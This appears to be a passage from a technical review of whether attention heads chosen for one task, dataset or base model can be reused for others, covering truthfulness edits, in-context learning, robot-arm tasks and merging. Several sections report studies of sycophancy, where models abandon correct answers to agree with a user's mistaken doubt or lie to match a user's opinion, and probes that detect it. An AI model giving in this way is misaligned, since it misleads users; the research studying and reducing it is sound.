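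The results also depend on how answers are scored. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which LoFiT's swap test used, Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads kept a slight advantage even with trained edits. LoFiT's finding that borrowed heads do worse is therefore compatible with their result for written answers, and the gap might have been smaller if Yin and colleagues had scored written answers in the swaps.

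Other work also finds that different head sets can serve one task about equally well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two ways of choosing heads whose activations transfer a task from a prompt with examples to one without. In Gemma-2-2B, one method picked heads in layers 12 to 15 and the other mostly in layers 6 to 9. The sets overlapped little, but neither method was consistently better. The best combination for a task almost always took its heads from one method and its vector from the other, so a comparison that changes both the heads and the vector can't show which caused a difference.

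When developers train the weights of selected heads instead of adding vectors, the advantage over random heads is again small. In *ALPS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with a version fine-tuned for a task and picked the 10% of heads whose weights differed most. They then fine-tuned the base model, updating attention weights only in those heads. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.4% over eight benchmarks with the selected heads, 50.4% with random heads, 51.2% with all heads and 49.8% with every attention head frozen. These averages span less than three points, so borrowed heads cannot do much worse than selected ones on average.

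### Later swap tests

Lai and colleagues reran LoFiT on newer models but did not swap heads between tasks. In their tests, LoFiT did worse than no edit on the knowledge test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on commonsense reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 69.9%. If editing a task's own heads does worse than no edit, comparing them with borrowed heads reveals little about which heads the task needs.

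The closest later experiment to LoFiT's swap test comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and 57 short tasks, such as translating a word or picking the only adjective from a list. For each task, they showed the model prompts with ten worked examples and averaged every head's activation at the last token. This gives each head a vector t for the task. They then learned a number α between 0 and 1 for each head, which controls how far the vector replaces the head's activation z when the prompt has no examples:

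z ← (1 − α)z + αt

Most values of α ended up near 0 or 1, so for the swap test Park and colleagues rounded them and fully replaced the activations of heads with α above 0.5, about half of all heads. Without any replacement, the model averaged 9.9% on the 57 tasks. Replacing the selected heads' activations raised the average to 88.9%, while replacing the other heads' activations lowered it to 3.7%.

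The swap kept the vectors of the task being tested and changed only which heads received them, using the heads selected for each of the 57 tasks in turn. The table shows four of the tested tasks, with the task that supplied the heads in brackets.

| Task tested | Own heads | Best borrowed heads | Worst borrowed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective from five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective from three words) | 3.3% (verb from three words) |
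| Pick the alphabetically first of five words | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three words) | 5.7% (last of five words) |
| Translate English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (English to German) | 34.0% (person to instrument) |
| Translate English to Spanish | 82.9% | 84.4% (English to French) | 39.1% (person to instrument) |

Heads from a closely related task can work as well as a task's own heads, but heads from the wrong task can ruin the result. The alphabetical task loses half its accuracy even when the heads come from the same task with shorter lists. These losses are far larger than the 10 points lost in LoFiT, probably in part because Park and colleagues did not retrain the vectors after the swap. The table lists only the three best and three worst head sets for each of these tasks, so a typical swap falls somewhere in between.

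Because the sets are so large, this test also measures something different from LoFiT's. Two random halves of a model's heads share half their members on average, so even an unrelated task's set probably contains many of the right heads, and the swap can fail because of the wrong heads it adds. Replacing the activations of the unselected half lowered the result from 9.9% to 3.7%, which also suggests that the wrong heads can do harm. The swaps themselves have no random-head baseline, and a failure with half of all heads does not show that a set of 3% would fail too.

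Some researchers instead ablate (remove) the heads that matter for one task and measure how much performance drops on others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) did this with heads that help a model recognize the kind of task from the examples in its prompt. It selected the top 3% using SST-2, a set of movie reviews labeled positive or negative. In three Llama models, ablating these heads reduced accuracy to near zero on another set of movie reviews and on two datasets where the task is to judge whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell less on a question-classification dataset and in two Qwen models. The heads that help a model learn how inputs map to answers varied much more between datasets.

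*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in video models, with heads ranked by their importance for recognizing actions. In the V-JEPA model, removing heads from the top of the ranking down quickly lowered accuracy on all four tasks tested, while removing about half of the heads, starting from the bottom, had little effect.

These experiments show that several tasks need some of the same heads. They don't show that editing those heads would improve each task, because a head that every task needs may be a poor place for a task-specific change.

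The heads chosen for one task can include both heads that are useful for many tasks and specialized ones. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) trains one weight per head for text classification. Two heads in layer 15 received large positive weights on every dataset. A head in layer 14 received a large positive weight only on a dataset of phishing web addresses, where it attended only to the word "Phishing". On the other datasets its attention had no clear pattern. Reusing the phishing heads for another classification task would therefore bring in two heads that help and at least one that probably does nothing.

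Using heads chosen for one task can also make another task worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) found small groups of heads whose removal improves a task. To explain this, they analyzed a simplified attention model trained on two tasks with conflicting features, and proved that training concentrates the conflicting features in particular heads. Removing those heads improved one task and made the other worse.

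## Whether similar tasks share more heads

In the swap test by Park and colleagues, heads from a closely related task could work as well as a task's own heads, while heads from an unrelated task could ruin the result. This suggests that more similar tasks share more heads. If so, a developer could judge from the descriptions of two tasks whether a head set is worth reusing. Testing this requires several pairs of tasks that vary in similarity, with the same selection score used for all of them. LoFiT's three tasks are too few, and every pair shared less than a third of its heads.

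### Five tasks for a robot arm

*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* reports the widest range of overlaps. It studies π0.5, a model that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions into movements of a robot arm. The researchers searched the 144 heads (18 layers of eight) in the part of the model that processes language. They recorded human operators steering the arm through five tasks: placing a marker in a mug, placing a green cube in a red bowl, picking up a red cube, pressing a button hard, and pushing a cup to a bowl.

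The selection method needs no training or ablation. For each moment in a demonstration, it finds the moments in other demonstrations of the same task where a head's activation was most similar. It then averages the operator's movements at those moments to predict the movement at the original moment. Each head is scored by the mean squared error of these predictions, and the 20 heads with the lowest error form the head set. A head therefore ranks high if its activations are similar in situations that call for similar movements.

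The overlaps between tasks range from 5% to 74%. These percentages fit the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads two sets share by the number that appear in either set. They can't be the fraction of 20 heads shared, because 74% of 20 is not a whole number. Two sets of 20 that share 17 heads have an index of 17/23, or 74%, and two that share two heads have an index of 2/38, or 5%. Random sets of 20 from 144 heads share 2.8 on average, so the least similar sets overlap no more than chance, while the most similar sets share most of their heads. The most similar pair of tasks is placing the marker in the mug and placing the cube in the bowl, both of which require the arm to grasp an object, carry it and release it.

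The researchers also measured self-overlap, the number of heads shared by sets selected for the same task from different samples of demonstrations. For the marker task, they selected heads separately from all 40 demonstrations, two random samples of 20, the first 20 and the last 20. Any two of the five resulting sets shared 14 to 18 heads. The marker and cube tasks share 17, which is within that range, even though they have no demonstrations in common. Most of the five marker samples do have demonstrations in common, which raises the self-overlap. This method therefore detects no difference between the heads the two tasks use.

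That is good evidence for the extremes and weaker evidence for a steady increase between them. The researchers name one similar pair but have no separate measure of how alike two tasks are. Five tasks form ten pairs, so even a pair picked in advance as the most alike would have a one in ten chance of sharing the most heads by luck. Which pair to pick is also unclear, since picking up a red cube is the first half of placing a cube in a bowl.

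The selection score measures how well a head predicts movements, so two tasks may share heads because the arm follows similar paths, even if the tasks mean different things. Placing a cup in a bowl and pushing a cup to a bowl have similar descriptions but need different movements. Comparing the heads chosen for two such tasks would show whether sharing depends more on similar movements or similar descriptions.

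Training on one task did not make the model good at both, even though the tasks share heads. When the researchers fine-tuned the marker task's heads on marker demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 72.5% of marker trials but only 25% of cube trials. When they fine-tuned the cube task's own heads on cube demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% of cube trials. Each figure comes from 40 trials and has a standard error of about seven points, far smaller than the gap between 25% and 80%. The overlap can help a developer choose which heads to train for the second task, but the model still needs that training.

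### Truthfulness and giving in to the user

Truthfulness and sycophancy seem closely related, because a model that gives in to a user's mistaken doubt ends up with a false answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied this in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the TruthfulQA questions and responded to each answer with a doubt such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B then changed 40.7% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

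They fitted a linear probe to each head, as in Inference-Time Intervention, to separate dialogues in which the model gave in from dialogues in which it kept its answer. They then compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes with the 32 best heads for truthfulness. The two sets share roughly ten heads, or about 32%.

Ten shared heads mean less here than they would in a larger model. Genadi and colleagues compared the effects of the two edits in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads. Two random sets of 32 would share 3.8 heads on average, so ten is between two and three times chance. In Llama 2-7B, it would be about ten times chance. Both sets also come from the same questions, which might be expected to produce more overlap than two separate datasets would. Repeating the selection on other questions would show how much of the difference between 10 and 32 is noise.

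Even the shared heads need different edits for the two tasks. A head's sycophancy and truthfulness probes point in slightly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. The negative sign makes sense because one probe points toward giving in and the other toward the truth, but the squared cosine is only about 0.05, so the directions overlap little. When Genadi and colleagues shifted activations in the truthful direction, the model's first and second answers both became more accurate, but it gave in about as often as before. Shifting them away from sycophancy made it give in less often, with little change in accuracy.

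The attention patterns may explain the modest overlap. The best sycophancy heads attend mostly to the end of the dialogue, where the user objects and the model apologizes. A single question from TruthfulQA contains neither, so it lacks the text these heads mostly attend to. Two behaviors can thus concern the same facts but depend on different parts of the prompt, which a developer could easily miss when comparing task descriptions.

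Pandey found a far higher overlap between sycophancy and lying about facts, 13 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B. He ranked heads by contrasting prompts, not by probe accuracy. The studies also differ in their models and in what they count as sycophancy, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in overlap comes from the ranking method. Still, it shows that two related behaviors may share most of their heads in one setup and a third of them in another.

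### Coding, mathematics and a score that penalizes sharing

*CASS* selects attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety, and the results seem to fit the idea that similar tasks share more heads. The top 20% of heads overlap little for many pairs of tasks, but they overlap moderately for coding and mathematics, which both involve structured reasoning.

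The purpose of the method explains the way it scores heads. It helps developers merge several fine-tuned models into one by adding up their weight changes. Changes for different tasks can interfere, so the method keeps each task's changes only in the components that matter most for that task. A ranking by sheer size of contribution would favor heads that are active on all tasks, which is why the score compares a head's contribution with its own average:

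S(h, t) = (A(h, t) − μ(h)) / μ(h)

Here A(h, t) is the average size of what head h adds to the residual stream on examples of task t, and μ(h) is the mean of A(h, t) over all tasks. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

For any head, the scores for the four tasks sum to zero, so no head can score above zero on all of them. With only two tasks, one score would always be the negative of the other, and the two sets could never share a head that scores above zero. Having more tasks weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose a head's contributions to the tasks vary independently around its typical level, following a normal distribution. Subtracting the average then gives the scores for any two of T tasks a correlation of −1/(T − 1), or −1/3 for four tasks. Two top-20% sets would share about 9% of their heads instead of the 20% expected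 by chance, and the Jaccard index would be about 0.045 instead of 0.11.

The low overlaps therefore result partly from the score, which tends to reduce overlap. A moderate overlap between coding and mathematics is stronger evidence that similar tasks share heads than it would be under a score without that tendency.

That overlap also depends on the other tasks in the comparison. For example, a head might contribute 12 each to coding and mathematics and 8 each to instruction following and safety (invented numbers). The average is 10, so the head scores 0.2 on both coding and mathematics and probably enters both sets. If physics and logic replaced instruction following and safety, and the head contributed 12 to each of those too, it would score zero on every task and enter none of the sets, even though its contributions to coding and mathematics were the same. The overlap thus measures whether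 coding and mathematics are more alike than the other tasks in the group, and is a poor measure of how many heads they share overall.

Layer depth probably affects the overlap too. The heads selected for coding and mathematics concentrate in deeper layers, while those for safety appear more often in shallower ones. This raises the overlap expected by chance between coding and mathematics and lowers it between safety and either of them. Four tasks also form only six pairs, so the pair that seems most alike would have the highest overlap by luck one time in six.

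### Recognizing a task and learning it

To answer a prompt with worked examples, a model must recognize which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and learn which answer goes with which input. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* scores heads separately for these two jobs.

Each word in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and the model favors the words whose vectors align best with the final residual stream. Let a be what a head adds to the stream at the last token, and let P be the projection onto the subspace spanned by the output vectors of the possible labels. The scores are:

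- Recognition: ‖P a‖
- Learning: the average of a·(u_y − u_y′) over all wrong labels y′, divided by ‖P a‖, where y is the correct label

A head scores high on recognition if it writes strongly in the direction of the labels as a group. It scores high on learning if most of what it writes there favors the correct label over the wrong ones.

The researchers selected the top 3% of heads by each score for seven text-classification datasets. They also selected induction heads, based on how strongly each head attends to the labels in the examples. Averaged over all 21 pairs of datasets, the Jaccard index was clearly higher for recognition heads and induction heads than for learning heads. Chance alone would give 0.015. Heads that recognize the possible answers therefore recur across tasks more than heads that pick the right answer.

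The learning heads may look more task-specific than they are. Their score divides by ‖P a‖, so a head that writes almost nothing in the direction of the labels can rank as high as one that writes a lot. This probably makes the ranking noisy, and only the self-overlap of the learning heads would show how much of the variation comes from the tasks.

An average over 21 pairs also can't show whether similar datasets share more heads than dissimilar ones. The ablation test mentioned earlier, in which the researchers removed the recognition heads found on the SST-2 movie reviews, comes closer because it covers six other datasets individually. Near-zero accuracy in this test means the model stopped giving any of the possible labels, since guessing among them would give an average accuracy of about 40% over the seven datasets.

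If likeness decided the outcome, MR, the other set of movie reviews, should suffer most. The results follow this only in part:

| Models | Strong damage from removing SST-2's recognition heads | Weaker damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models (3B to 8B) | MR, RTE, CB | TREC, SNLI |
| Yi-34B | SNLI, in place of MR | |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B | Similar datasets to Llama, but less damage overall | |

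The task in RTE, CB and SNLI is to judge whether one text follows from another, which has little to do with the movie reviews in MR. The task in TREC is to classify questions by type. Yet in the Llama models, performance fell about as much on RTE and CB as on MR. It fell less on SNLI, although SNLI prompts offer the same three answers as CB prompts (true, maybe or false). In Yi-34B, the dataset on which performance fell was not the most similar one. So similarity in subject matter does not predict which datasets depend on the same recognition heads.

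The model families may differ partly because some models need the examples more than others. Both Qwen models answered more than 20% of questions correctly without examples, considerably more than the other models did, so they may depend less on heads that read the labels from the prompt. The researchers also ran Yi-34B and Qwen2.5-32B in 4-bit precision, which stores the weights more coarsely. The three Llama models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models would be.

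The wording of the labels seems to matter more than the subject. Removing the recognition heads had little effect when the labels were arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", although the texts were the same. When SST-2's labels changed from "positive" and "negative" to "favourable" and "unfavourable", the heads found with the old labels still mattered. In five of the six models, removing them did more damage than removing heads chosen by a simpler score, which adds up a head's effects on the original label words. Similar labels thus go with shared heads, which would also explain why heads found with "positive" and "negative" affect RTE, if the models treat "true" and "false" as similar to those words. The experiment did not test whether they do.

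Another experiment combined two dissimilar tasks in one prompt. Given examples such as "France, big → Paris, small", the model had to name a country's capital and then the opposite of an adjective. Removing the recognition heads for either half clearly harmed performance on the other, while removing the learning heads had little effect. The recognition heads for the two halves also overlapped much more than the learning heads. Two tasks therefore need not be similar for their heads to overlap heavily. However, both halves came from the same prompts, and the heads may follow the prompt's format more than either task.

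### Where the gradient appears

Only the robot tasks clearly show overlap ranging from chance to the level of self-overlap, and even there the evidence covers only the two ends of that range. CASS adds one pair in the expected order, but its score makes the size of the difference hard to interpret. The sycophancy comparison and the ablation tests do not fit a simple rule that more similar tasks share more heads.

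This is partly because some selection scores leave little room for overlap to increase with task similarity. The robot study scores each head by its prediction error on one task at a time, so two tasks' sets can overlap by any amount. Recognition scores favor heads that do a general job, so unrelated tasks can share almost as many heads as related ones. CASS removes the general heads, which lowers all the overlaps.

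A score that is about the same for most heads would also hide any tendency for similar tasks to share more heads. The robot researchers also tried ranking heads by how well they distinguish the target task from other tasks. The best 20 heads identified the task correctly in 86.75% of cases, compared with 82.5% for 20 random heads and 81.25% for the worst 20. With differences this small, the choice of examples could decide much of the ranking, and the sets for two similar tasks would then overlap little more than the sets for any other two. The researchers dropped this method.

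The seven classification datasets would allow a better test than any so far. Four of the 21 pairs are closely related, namely the two sets of movie reviews and the three pairs among RTE, CB and SNLI. Comparing their overlap with that of the other 17 pairs, separately for recognition and learning heads, would show whether similar tasks share more heads of either kind. Overlap seems more likely to rise with task similarity for the learning heads, because they connect inputs to answers.

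Until someone runs such a test, similarity between two tasks is a weak guide to whether they share heads, and measuring is often quick. Once the robot researchers had recorded the activations, they selected heads in 0.2 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for a method that disturbs each head in turn and 93 for one that searches by training. When selection is this fast, a developer who has examples of the new task can select heads for it directly instead of guessing from the old one.

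## The same behavior on other datasets

A developer who has chosen heads for truthful answering on one benchmark usually wants truthful answers to other questions too. This looks easier than moving to a new task because only the data change. Several groups have tested whether heads chosen for truthfulness transfer to other datasets. Their results conflict, partly because "transfer" can mean three things, and testing for one provides little evidence about the others.

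### Three claims called transfer

Edit reuse is the claim that a finished edit also improves the model's answers on a new dataset, with the heads, vectors and strength unchanged.

Reusing a set of heads means keeping the heads but computing new vectors from examples in the new dataset. LoFiT's swap test did this between tasks. As in that test, the reused heads must outperform random heads, not just the unedited model.

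To measure ranking agreement, the developer scores every head again on the new dataset and counts how many of the original heads rank at the top. This tests the selection itself and doesn't use the model's answers. The count means little unless it is compared with the chance overlap and the self-overlap.

None of these claims implies another. An edit may work on new data even if ranking the heads again on that data would pick different ones, because different sets of heads can serve one task about equally well. An edit may also fail even if both rankings pick the same heads, because those heads may separate true from false answers along a different direction on the new data. Similarly, sycophancy and truthfulness share heads in Gemma-3-4B, but those heads needed a different edit for each behavior.

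### Edits built on TruthfulQA and used elsewhere

Li and colleagues took the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA and applied them, with no further tuning, to LLaMA-7B on three other benchmarks. Natural Questions contains 3,610 real Google queries, TriviaQA has about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply only a true answer, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write a plausible false one for each question. They counted how often the model gave the true answer the higher probability.

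Yin and colleagues later ran the same three tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat after editing it on TruthfulQA. The table shows accuracy in both studies.

| Model and edit | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no edit | 46.6% | 89.6% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 51.3% | 91.1% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, no edit | 62.9% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI | 60.6% | 72.7% | 37.3% |
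| Llama 2-7B-Chat, LoFiT | 64.4% | 76.7% | 40.5% |

In LLaMA-7B, ITI improved all three scores. Li and colleagues interpreted the gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA cautiously, mainly as a sign that the edit does no harm on unfamiliar questions. On Natural Questions, ITI moved the model from slightly below to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between one true and one false answer.

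In Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI lowered all three scores, although it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 33.7% to 40.0%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, but together they show that an ITI edit can't be relied on to help outside TruthfulQA, even in models of the same size from the same developer.

LoFiT did better in the chat model, mostly because it didn't lower scores on the other datasets. It added 20.8 points on TruthfulQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.2 on each of the other two. This supports edit reuse only in a weak sense, since the edit is safe to leave in place but almost none of its benefit transfers. That may be because a model can repeat a misconception TruthfulQA asks about even when it has the right answer stored, while many wrong answers to trivia questions probably come from missing knowledge, which a constant vector can't supply.

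Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT carries over well because it changes so few numbers, about 12,000 in this model. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains about 4 million, lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 60.0% to 58.8%, while LoFiT raised it to 60.5%. But the size of the edit can't be the whole explanation, because ITI is also a small edit and had the lowest average, 56.9%.

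### Non-linear ITI and other tests

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) changes two parts of ITI. It replaces the linear probe with a small one-hidden-layer neural network, and it averages activations over the last few tokens of an answer instead of using only the last one. The researchers chose heads and vectors on TruthfulQA, then tested a Llama 2-7B model on MMLU and on two sets of science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA.

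| Benchmark | No edit | ITI | Non-linear ITI | KL, ITI | KL, non-linear ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 33.5% | 36.4% | 50.2% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| ARC | 41.2% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| MMLU | 38.5% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.3% | 30.5% | 33.9% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Non-linear ITI improved results on every benchmark, by 1.8 to 6.6 points outside TruthfulQA and by 16.7 points on it. The table also reports KL divergence, which measures how far an edit moves the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. That text is the same for every benchmark, so an unchanged edit would have the same KL value in every row. The values differ, so the strength or the number of heads must have differed too. The edit was therefore reused with some adjustment for each benchmark, and if Hoscilowicz and colleagues adjusted the settings to maximize accuracy, the gains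 are somewhat overstated.

MMLU is the only benchmark these studies share. ITI changed the MMLU score by +4.5 points in LLaMA-7B, by −3.0 in the test by Yin and colleagues, and by +0.1 in the test by Hoscilowicz and colleagues, who used a very weak edit for that test.

ITI did no better on more recent models. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, ran it as a baseline on three chat models with 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. On MMLU, it scored 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than ordinary prompting with a few worked examples. Across the three models and seven multiple-choice benchmarks, ITI beat this kind of prompting in one of 21 comparisons, by 0.02 points, and tied in two. On a set of math problems, it scored 15 to 22 points lower. These results caution against using ITI to raise general accuracy, but they don't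 show whether the heads, the vectors or the strength caused the losses.

### Faithful to the prompt or true of the world

An answer is faithful to its context if it agrees with a text or picture in the prompt, and true if it agrees with the facts, which a model has to recall from training unless the prompt contains them. An answer is usually both. But if the prompt includes an old article that names a former prime minister as the current one, an answer faithful to the article is false.

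TruthfulQA supplies no passage, so it tests what the model recalls. HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, includes a passage with each question. In one example, the passage places a mountain in the Lake District National Park, and the false answer places it in the Yorkshire Dales. A head could detect this error by comparing the answer with the passage, without any knowledge of English geography.

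HaluEval can't fully separate the two abilities, because its passages are mostly ordinary reference text and a probe could also learn to use world knowledge. Choi and colleagues also used PhD, a dataset whose texts misdescribe images, which separates the abilities better. They counted a language model's answer as correct if it agreed with the text. The model never sees the image and can't have learned the answer in training, so it can only get the answer from the text.

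Choi and colleagues ran the closest test of whether context-faithful heads also help with world knowledge, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. They scored each head by how well a probe on it separated faithful from made-up HaluEval answers. They then strengthened or weakened each head according to its score and had the model answer TruthfulQA questions. GPT-5.1 graded every answer from 0 to 1 for truthfulness and for informativeness.

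| Edit | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 25.6% |
| ITI, using TruthfulQA | 57.6% | 27.8% |
| HaluEval scores from the base model | 56.9% | 27.0% |
| HaluEval scores from the chat model itself | 55.4% | 29.0% |

Truthfulness rose by half a point with one set of HaluEval scores and fell by a point with the other, so there was no clear gain in truthfulness. Choi and colleagues describe truthfulness as comparable to ITI's and informativeness as better, and the informativeness claim holds for the chat model's own scores. Each figure averages three grading runs, which reduces noise from the grader but not from the choice of questions. With 817 questions, the standard error of a single score could be as high as 1.7 points, which is larger than the change in truthfulness between the unedited model and any of the edited ones.

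The result doesn't clearly show a failure either. ITI gained only 1.2 points even though its heads and vectors came from TruthfulQA itself, so there was little room for any edit to show an advantage. When Yin and colleagues tested ITI in the same model on the multiple-choice version, it gained 6.3 points, so differences between the HaluEval edits might have been clearer on that version.

The experiment is therefore inconclusive about edit reuse. It provides no evidence on head-set reuse, because the edit scales all the heads and uses no vectors. Scaling may also be poorly suited to this kind of reuse, because a head that checks answers against a passage writes little when there is no passage, which leaves little to scale.

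### Truth probes on new datasets

Other researchers have studied whether a probe that detects true answers on one dataset also works on another. Most of these probes use the whole residual stream, so they give evidence about the directions an edit might use but only indirect evidence about heads.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They measured transfer with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Most probes, including those for biology and arithmetic questions, did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. The exceptions were the probes for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, three sets of factual questions, which worked on one another's datasets.

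Combining datasets did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. Azizian and colleagues also searched for the best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions. That also did worse, so the seventh probe's direction was not a mixture of the other six.

They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream. The probes for Natural Questions and TriviaQA shared more than 30% of the numbers they used, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. As with head sets, the overlap expected by chance depends on how many numbers each probe uses. Sparse training also tends to keep one of several correlated numbers almost arbitrarily, so two probes can detect much the same signal using different numbers.

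*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on true and false statements of one type (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) also worked on the other four types. But they almost entirely failed on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its own answer to match a user's opinion (AUROC about 0.55). They failed similarly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

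The five types of statement are mostly short claims that Ying and colleagues generated in the same way. The seven datasets of Azizian and colleagues range from trivia to math word problems, and their labels depend on the model's own mistakes. A probe can probably transfer between topics more easily than between kinds of error.

Part of the disagreement may also come from how the studies compare directions. Azizian and colleagues used the ordinary cosine similarity, which was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes. Ying and colleagues weighted it by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

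cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probes' weight vectors. The weighting discounts dimensions along which the activations barely vary, since these have little effect on how a probe ranks examples. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can therefore be almost perpendicular by the ordinary cosine and still rank examples in much the same way. Azizian and colleagues measured their probes' failures directly, so those results stand, but "orthogonal" may exaggerate how separate the directions are.

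Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets together, including the two kinds of lying, and it did well on all of them. The datasets therefore share a direction, but this doesn't show that the probe would work on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Pushing activations along the shared direction slightly lowered performance, while pushing along directions specific to one type of statement made the model more confident in correct answers. This is a reason for developers to compute new vectors for each dataset rather than reuse a finished edit, at least when editing the residual stream.

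Model size may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes still work when statements contain a negation. Its probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes transferred well between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and generally transferred better in chat models than in base models. The tests of ITI and LoFiT outside TruthfulQA all used models of about 7 billion parameters, so edits might carry over better in larger ones.

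The clearest success on new datasets comes from CORAL, a method by Miao and colleagues that edits no heads. It trains a small neural network on the residual stream to predict how far the model's probability for each answer option is from the ideal, then corrects the probabilities. They trained it on 10,000 questions from two benchmarks and applied it unchanged to four others. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 10 to 12 points on ARC and by 1 to 4 on the math problems. The correction can be reused across datasets, but it needs a list of answer options, so it can't steer free text.

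### Ranking the heads again

The experiments above mostly reuse a finished edit, sometimes with a new strength. None of them tests whether a truthfulness head set can be reused on a second truthfulness dataset with new vectors computed there. There is also little evidence on whether head rankings agree across datasets.

Choi and colleagues made the closest comparison. They correlated head scores from different datasets and still found a clear relation within a model family. But they compared a base model with its multimodal descendants, so both the model and the data changed. A correlation over all heads also doesn't show how many of the top 3% of heads stay the same.

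Non-linear ITI gives a reason to expect the top heads to change from one dataset to another. Using a neural-network probe, Hoscilowicz and colleagues found truth-related information in many more heads than linear probes suggest, with the largest difference in the first six layers. If many heads carry the signal about equally well, small differences decide which ones are selected, and a new dataset could easily reorder them. Some of these heads may not be useful to edit, though, because adding a constant vector may not exploit a signal that only a non-linear probe can read.

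The number of examples used to score heads also matters. For Qwen2.5-7B, Choi and colleagues scored heads using 292 HaluEval examples and again using 2,920. Scaling heads by these scores raised accuracy on the remaining questions from 26.9% to 34.7% with the small sample and to 58.9% with the large one. A few hundred examples may therefore be too few for comparing two datasets, because a second sample from the same dataset might rank the heads differently.

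A direct test would take little compute. Choi and colleagues needed 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU to record activations and train probes for about 10,000 examples. A researcher could rank the heads of one model on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using two separate samples of each dataset to measure how much its own rankings overlap. If heads behave like the residual-stream probes of Azizian and colleagues, the rankings for TriviaQA and Natural Questions should agree. It is much less certain that either would agree with the ranking for TruthfulQA, the dataset on which most of these edits were built.

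## From a base model to its descendants

Most models in everyday use are made by training a base model further, for example to chat, to read images or to specialize in medicine. If heads keep their functions through this training, a developer can score them once in the base model and reuse the scores in every descendant. Choi and colleagues report this for heads that separate context-faithful answers from made-up ones. Their claim depends on what counts as the same head in two models.

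### What makes two heads the same

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order does not affect the result. Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that reordering a layer's heads, moving each head's matrices together, does not change the function the model computes. "Head 14 of layer 12" is therefore only a storage position. Training from random weights gives that position no particular job, so a second training run may put the same job in head 3, in another layer, or across several heads.

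Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps that don't reorder the heads. Head 14 of layer 12 in the chat version therefore began with the weights of the same-numbered head in the base model, but it may no longer have the same function.

The coordinates of a head's activation z are arbitrary too. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the head's value matrix V with MV and its output matrix W with WM⁻¹ changes z to Mz but leaves the vector the head writes to the residual stream unchanged. An offset vector or probe fitted to z in one model therefore has no meaning in a separately trained model, even in a head that does the same job. A descendant starts with the same coordinates as its base model.

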